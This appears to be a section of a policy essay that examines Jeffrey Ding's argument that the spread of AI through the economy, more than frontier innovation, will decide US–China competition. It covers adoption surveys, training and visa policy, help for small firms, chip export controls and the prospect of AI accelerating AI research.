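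In a June 2026 interview with the bank UBS, Ding said it would be "very surprising" for China to come out ahead in the long-term AI competition. He acknowledged that China had exceptional AI companies and universities, but said it lagged well behind in cloud computing and in digitising business records. He also argued that Chinese companies were less willing to pay for language models, which weakened the case for investing in data centres.

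Like the 2020 rankings, these arguments mostly concern where China stands rather than whether it is catching up. His point about payment is also weaker than it looks. Chinese firms can use many good models without buying a subscription, so low spending may be a sign of cheap AI as well as of low use.

### What the surveys count

Surveys of AI use give conflicting evidence on whether China has the same deficit there. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Richard Gray and Michael Gary compare three of them. The software company SAS published a survey of organisations in 2024, the consultancy McKinsey published a survey of businesses in March 2025, and Microsoft estimated how many people of working age used AI.

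China Innovation Watch also compares the official count of Chinese users, from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), with a figure for American adults. S&P Global (2026) asked online adults in China, India and South Korea about their use of AI but has no matching American figure.

| Survey or estimate | Who it covers | What counts as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
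| SAS, 2024 | Organisations | "Using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Respondents to a business survey | Regular use for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age population | Use of AI tools | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| CNNIC and a US survey, 2025 | China: whole population; US: working-age adults | China: use in the past six months; US: any use | 42.8% | 54.6% |
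| S&P Global, August 2026 | Online adults | Use of generative AI | 89% | No figure |

The SAS results look best for China, but the survey also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. McKinsey's totals include both people who use AI only for work, who are more common in Greater China, and people who use it at work and at home, who are more common in North America. Gray and Gary also describe these totals as shares of organisations, but the totals match the sums of the figures for individual respondents.

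Microsoft's estimates show a persistent American lead over China in AI use. The Wire China (2026) reports a Chinese figure of 16.3% for 2025, while Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* gives an American figure of 31.3% for the first quarter of 2026. Yet CNNIC counted 602 million Chinese users at the end of 2025, almost four times as many as Microsoft's 16.3% implies. Microsoft relies on its own data, which probably capture less of the activity in Chinese phone apps, while CNNIC counts anyone who tried a chatbot even once in six months.

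The American lead in the CNNIC comparison may also be an illusion, because CNNIC divides the number of Chinese users by the whole population, including children and pensioners, while the American figure covers only working-age adults. If all 602 million Chinese users were of working age, they would make up about 62% of that group, compared with 54.6% in the US. Some users are certainly younger or older, so China's true working-age share is lower and could be above or below the American figure.

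None of these numbers separates out the small and medium-sized firms that Ding's argument focuses on, though there are a few hints that such firms are adopting AI. Wong (2026), in *Small firms in mainland China adopting AI more readily than large ones*, quotes Zhou Yuxiang, the head of an industrial software company, who finds family businesses more open to AI agents than large firms, where risk officers intervene. But Zhou sells software to these businesses and probably meets the more enthusiastic ones.

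### Why intensity is the better test

Ding told UBS that he would discount surveys. If 90% of businesses in an industry report using AI, he said, the number is probably more misleading than informative, because people interpret the question differently and embellish their answers.

Even honest answers would miss much of what matters for economic growth. Suppose all firms in two countries are the same size. If 90% of firms in the first country use AI and each cuts its costs by 0.5%, the country's firms save 0.45% of their costs overall. If only 40% use it in the second country but each cuts its costs by 5%, the overall saving is 2%. The first country would still rank higher in a survey of adoption.

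Some evidence suggests that Chinese firms resemble those in the first country. In Caixin Global's *McKinsey's China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven't Reaped the Benefits* (2026), McKinsey's head in China says Chinese companies are the most active in adopting AI but struggle to turn its use into business value. The problem also exists outside China. In McKinsey's worldwide survey of November 2025, fewer than 10% of companies had deployed AI across the whole organisation.

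Ding prefers to look at hiring and at counts of tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Job advertisements for machine learning engineers in farming or logistics would suggest that firms in those industries were building AI into their work. Token counts show how heavily people use AI, though Ding concedes that some of that use is wasteful or recreational. They also leave out many firms that run downloaded models on their own machines, which matters especially in China, where such models are popular.

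A fair test would compare small firms across many industries, in places like the inland province of Qinghai and Ding's home state of Iowa. It would measure how much AI they use per worker and whether they have changed how they work. Ding would be wrong about AI if the Chinese firms used it as heavily and as productively as the American ones, even if China still lagged in cloud computing. He could still be right if heavy use were limited to large companies in a few rich cities, even if almost every Chinese adult with an internet connection had tried a chatbot.

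## What Ding recommends on talent, adoption and export controls

Ding thinks the United States is already better placed than China to spread AI, so most of his advice is about keeping that advantage. He has given it to Congress and its advisers several times. In 2019 he testified to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission about China's AI capabilities, policies and industry. He returned in February 2023 for a hearing on education and workforce training, and that September he appeared before the Senate intelligence committee.

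### Advice to Congress

Ding made nearly the same recommendations at both 2023 hearings. He began by urging calm. He told the commission that leaving policy unchanged is sometimes defensible, because even popular industrial policies can backfire. He also asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on technical questions from 1972 to 1995, so that legislators would get more balanced comparisons of the two countries. Finally, he wanted more money for community colleges and for services that help small businesses adopt AI. He complained that Washington usually responds to any strategic technology by spending more on research.

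In the Senate, Ding added that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". He argued that Chinese language models were years behind, held back by censorship, shortages of chips and good Chinese-language data, and a habit of waiting for Western laboratories to open up new approaches.

That argument is weaker now that Chinese models trail American ones by only months. A rule that delayed American models by half a year would have left the United States comfortably ahead in 2023, but might not today. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, says American policy is at a crossroads for this reason. Ding could still reply that a few months' lead in models matters little in the long run. But his theory then gives reason to worry instead about regulation that makes AI harder for ordinary firms to use. When EIG's interviewer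 asked whether the United States had too many such rules, Ding talked about training.

### Preparing for a marathon

By 2025 Ding was urging the United States to adopt a national strategy for AI diffusion, as well as to stay calm. In his RAND paper he argued that the country was preparing for the wrong race, and he devoted most of the paper to how it could carry out such a strategy.

People who believe in the innovation sprint expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence to gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a government should concentrate on the leading laboratories and deny rivals the means to catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this belief led the Biden administration to focus on chips as the way to block China. A government preparing for Ding's diffusion marathon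 would instead spend more on training and on helping firms adopt AI.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly treats AI competition as a marathon, since it names slow adoption as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. But in an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding compared the plan to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". He said that overall the administration had done far more to damage America's ability to spread AI over the coming decades than to improve it.

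### Training more engineers

Ding's case for ordinary engineers starts with America's success before 1914, when Germany led in science. Ding (2024) reports in *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that in 1907 American manufacturers had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. American universities had also turned chemical engineering into a profession with common methods, which graduates brought to glassmaking, food processing and oil refining.

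An engineering discipline turns what a few experts know into procedures that many people can follow. Ding told EIG, for example, that a standard procedure would let people with modest training adapt a language model to their own industry. A small elite can invent the procedure but cannot apply it in every food plant and clinic that might use it.

Companies left to themselves may train too few such people, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and adds $15,000 to what a worker produces, but half of that gain goes to the worker's next employer. The first employer would lose $2,500 by paying for the course, even though the economy would gain $5,000. Ding favors public support for this reason. He recommends more backing for community colleges and praises Canadian internships that companies and universities fund together. He also wants the government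 to carry out the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which received much less money, and received it more slowly, than the act's subsidies for chip factories.

It is harder to say what the courses should teach. Ding pointed out that a training policy written two or three years before the interview might have prepared people for image recognition and missed the rise of language models. He prefers the American system, in which each university sets its own curriculum, to China's nationwide AI major. He also conceded that adopting AI agents might mostly require communicating with them well. In that case, people who know their industry thoroughly may matter more than additional AI engineers, and the number of university AI programs would be a poor guide to which country is better prepared.

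### Admitting Chinese students

Ding criticises the United States for denying visas to Chinese graduate students in advanced technical fields, a policy meant to stop knowledge from leaking to China. He thinks this gives up an advantage for little gain, since no country has managed to keep a foundational technology to itself. He counts openness to foreign engineers among America's advantages over Japan in the computer age.

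The benefit depends on how many students stay. Those who go home take their skills with them, and some may work for the Chinese military, so even if Ding is right, there is still a case for screening applicants in a few sensitive fields. Graduate students in advanced fields are also closer to a scientific elite than to the ordinary engineers he emphasises. They help diffusion mainly if they later teach or work in ordinary firms.

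Recent figures suggest that the United States is becoming less attractive to researchers. Asaf (2026), in *"Sharp" Fall in Research Mobility Between EU, US and China*, reports a European Commission finding that 45% fewer researchers moved from the European Union to the United States in 2025 than in 2023. For the first time, more Chinese researchers chose Europe than the United States. In October 2026 President Trump announced $6 billion for American science, including support for American students, but Custer (2026), in *You Can’t Build Golden Science Without Global Talent*, argues that hostility to immigration could undermine the plan. The fall in European arrivals fits Ding's complaint about the administration, although part of it may have come before Trump took office in January 2025, and researchers are only a small part of the workforce Ding has in mind.

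### Helping small firms

Ding also wants the government to help small firms directly. He recommends applied technology centers, which test equipment and adapt research to industrial needs, and field services that send specialists to businesses. His model for the field services is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of advisers to manufacturers. NIST, the federal agency that runs the network, says the network's centers already assess whether firms are ready for AI, train staff and help plan projects.

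The network is small by international standards. ITIF's *Accelerating Digital Technology Adoption Among SMEs* (2024) calls it chronically underfunded and estimates that, relative to the size of their economies, Germany spends 6.2 times as much as the United States on modernising small and medium-sized firms, and Japan 54 times as much. According to SeedAI's *AI Ready America Workshop Report*, about 100 experts who met to discuss the wider problem thought that the United States already has suitable institutions, from farm advisory services to libraries, but that these lack staff and steady funding.

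The Japanese figure should make Ding more cautious. Japan is his main example of a country that was slow to adopt computers, and if it spent anything like this much on small firms at the time, the money did not solve the problem. NIST's evidence is mostly success stories, such as a Georgia center that helped a company called CJB Industries use AI to cut costs. These show that advisers can help, but not how many of the firms would have adopted AI anyway, which a government would need to know before expanding the service.

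### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has often changed the rules. China Daily reported that the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect. That rule concerned the spread of chips between countries, which is not what Ding means by diffusion.

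The administration also blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, then allowed them in July. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200. David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute in June 2026 that the administration's policy was still to keep the most advanced American chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, out of China.

Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries. In 2023 Ding told the Senate that these companies could legally rent advanced American chips from cloud providers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this route by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Congress may go further with the proposed Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips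 remain in authorised places, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

### What Ding supports and opposes

Ding opposes cutting China off from AI as a whole. In *The Innovation Fallacy* he called this unfeasible, and in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) he recommended "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to technology. But he told EIG that the Biden administration's idea of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few sensitive technologies, was useful because it could keep friction in those areas from affecting the whole economy. He did not say which chips those limits should cover. His 2023 testimony recommended neither tightening the chip controls nor lifting them.

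He also worries about what would happen if broad controls worked. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that a "peaking power", a country whose long boom is ending, tends to become more aggressive. Ding concludes from this that a weak China might threaten the United States more than a stable one would. This is a serious concern, but it doesn't fit well with his forecast. If a diffusion deficit is going to slow China's growth anyway, the United States will face a peaking power with or without controls.

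### The case for controls

Ding himself has provided some of the evidence in favour of controls. He told the Senate that chip shortages were slowing the development of Chinese language models. He and Jenny Xiao had found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, appeared to have been trained with much less computing power than recommended.

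Ding can accept all this and still oppose broad controls, because he does not think the best model decides the contest. But chips are also needed to run AI. Training a model takes a lot of computing power but happens only occasionally, while every question a worker asks and every task an agent performs adds to the computing power needed. A country that wants AI in all its offices and factories therefore needs many chips, and controls could slow the diffusion that Ding considers decisive.

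Chinese executives have made the same point. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the US–China gap in AI adoption in the short term. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, said the restrictions forced Chinese firms to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

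Feith concludes that computing power is China's main weak point in AI. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the United States should not let its hardware power Chinese data centers, whether they are used to train advanced models or to compete for customers. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

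This argument weakens one popular use of Ding's work. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) cites his book to argue against export controls, on the grounds that using a technology matters more than developing it first. That conclusion does not follow if using AI widely takes scarce chips. How much controls slow diffusion depends on whether China lacks chips more than it lacks people who can put AI to work. If Ding is right that skills are the main obstacle, many Chinese firms could not make good use of more chips, and controls would affect adoption less than Wang Qi suggests.

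### The case against controls

Export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding says many Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips, partly because their engineers are used to CUDA, Nvidia's software. If those companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on better products. Over time Nvidia could lose its dominance, and the United States would lose the source of its leverage.

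Hao Chen, who thinks local governments and state money can spread AI quickly in China, makes a similar case in the interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia. He accepts that American policy slowed Chinese labs but argues that it also spurred Chinese chipmaking and may harm American interests.

It is hard to tell how much of China's progress in chips the controls caused. According to a 2025 commentary in the Taipei Times, Beijing wanted self-reliance before the controls began, but outside pressure made it try harder. When the commentary was published, most large Chinese technology companies had yet to place major orders for Huawei's AI chips. By December 2026, DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for a substantial share of the live traffic on one of its models. Ding and Chen would expect this, and it matters for diffusion because the chips were serving users. But it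 does not show that Huawei can supply enough chips for the whole economy.

Export controls may also fail, according to the Internet Governance Project, because they divide the United States from friendly countries that receive worse access, and because better software can partly replace computing power. Liang's estimate suggests that software gains had not yet made up for the lost hardware.

The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Export controls hurt China now, but a stronger Huawei would harm the United States later. Someone who expects the contest to end within a few years has good reason to accept that trade-off, but Ding expects it to last for decades and so has good reason to reject it.

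### If AI speeds up AI research

The most serious objection to treating the AI competition as a marathon is that one country could gain an overwhelming lead before AI diffuses widely. AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then help build even better ones. Ding told EIG that people in American national security circles raise this objection most often. In their scenario, the winner suddenly has the equivalent of a hundred million programmers and uses them to launch cyberattacks or gain some other decisive military advantage.

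Ding answered in 2024 that putting such systems to use would still be messy, because people would have to monitor them and organisations would have to change how they worked. He did not claim to have refuted the objection. He thought the debate needed both his own reasoning from the history of similar technologies and his critics' reasoning from what they see inside the laboratories.

Evidence from inside the laboratories has since become more favourable to his critics. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot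 fully check the estimate, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster progress can widen the gap in capability between two laboratories even if the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reaches each level of capability six months after an American one. If the American laboratory doubles its pace and the Chinese one still trails by six months, the gap between their models on any given day also doubles. The acceleration METR estimates therefore makes a short lead more valuable than it was when Ding wrote his book. The estimate does not show that the acceleration will continue, or that a lead in models gives a country lasting power.

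In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for a position close to Ding's on that last point. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check, where it is improving fastest, and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR measured well-specified tasks, so its estimate may be a poor guide to how quickly AI is improving at the less clearly defined work most firms do.

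This is a good answer on economic growth, because a hospital must still change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes, however capable the model is. It is a weaker answer to the military scenario, because a cyberattack does not require millions of firms to reorganise. One government agency with enough computing power might be able to carry it out. Ding's studies of electricity suggest that armies also absorb new technology slowly, but AI, unlike electricity, can write its own software, which may speed up its adoption.

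Governments do not have to base every policy on one forecast of how AI will develop. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, matches a different American strategy to each view, while Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five simultaneous races, including the spread of AI through the economy. Ding's proposals for small firms would be worth trying whether the competition is a sprint or a marathon, since they can bring results within a few years. New community college programs take longer. The forecast matters most for chip controls, because delaying China by a few years could be decisive in a sprint but make little difference in a marathon.
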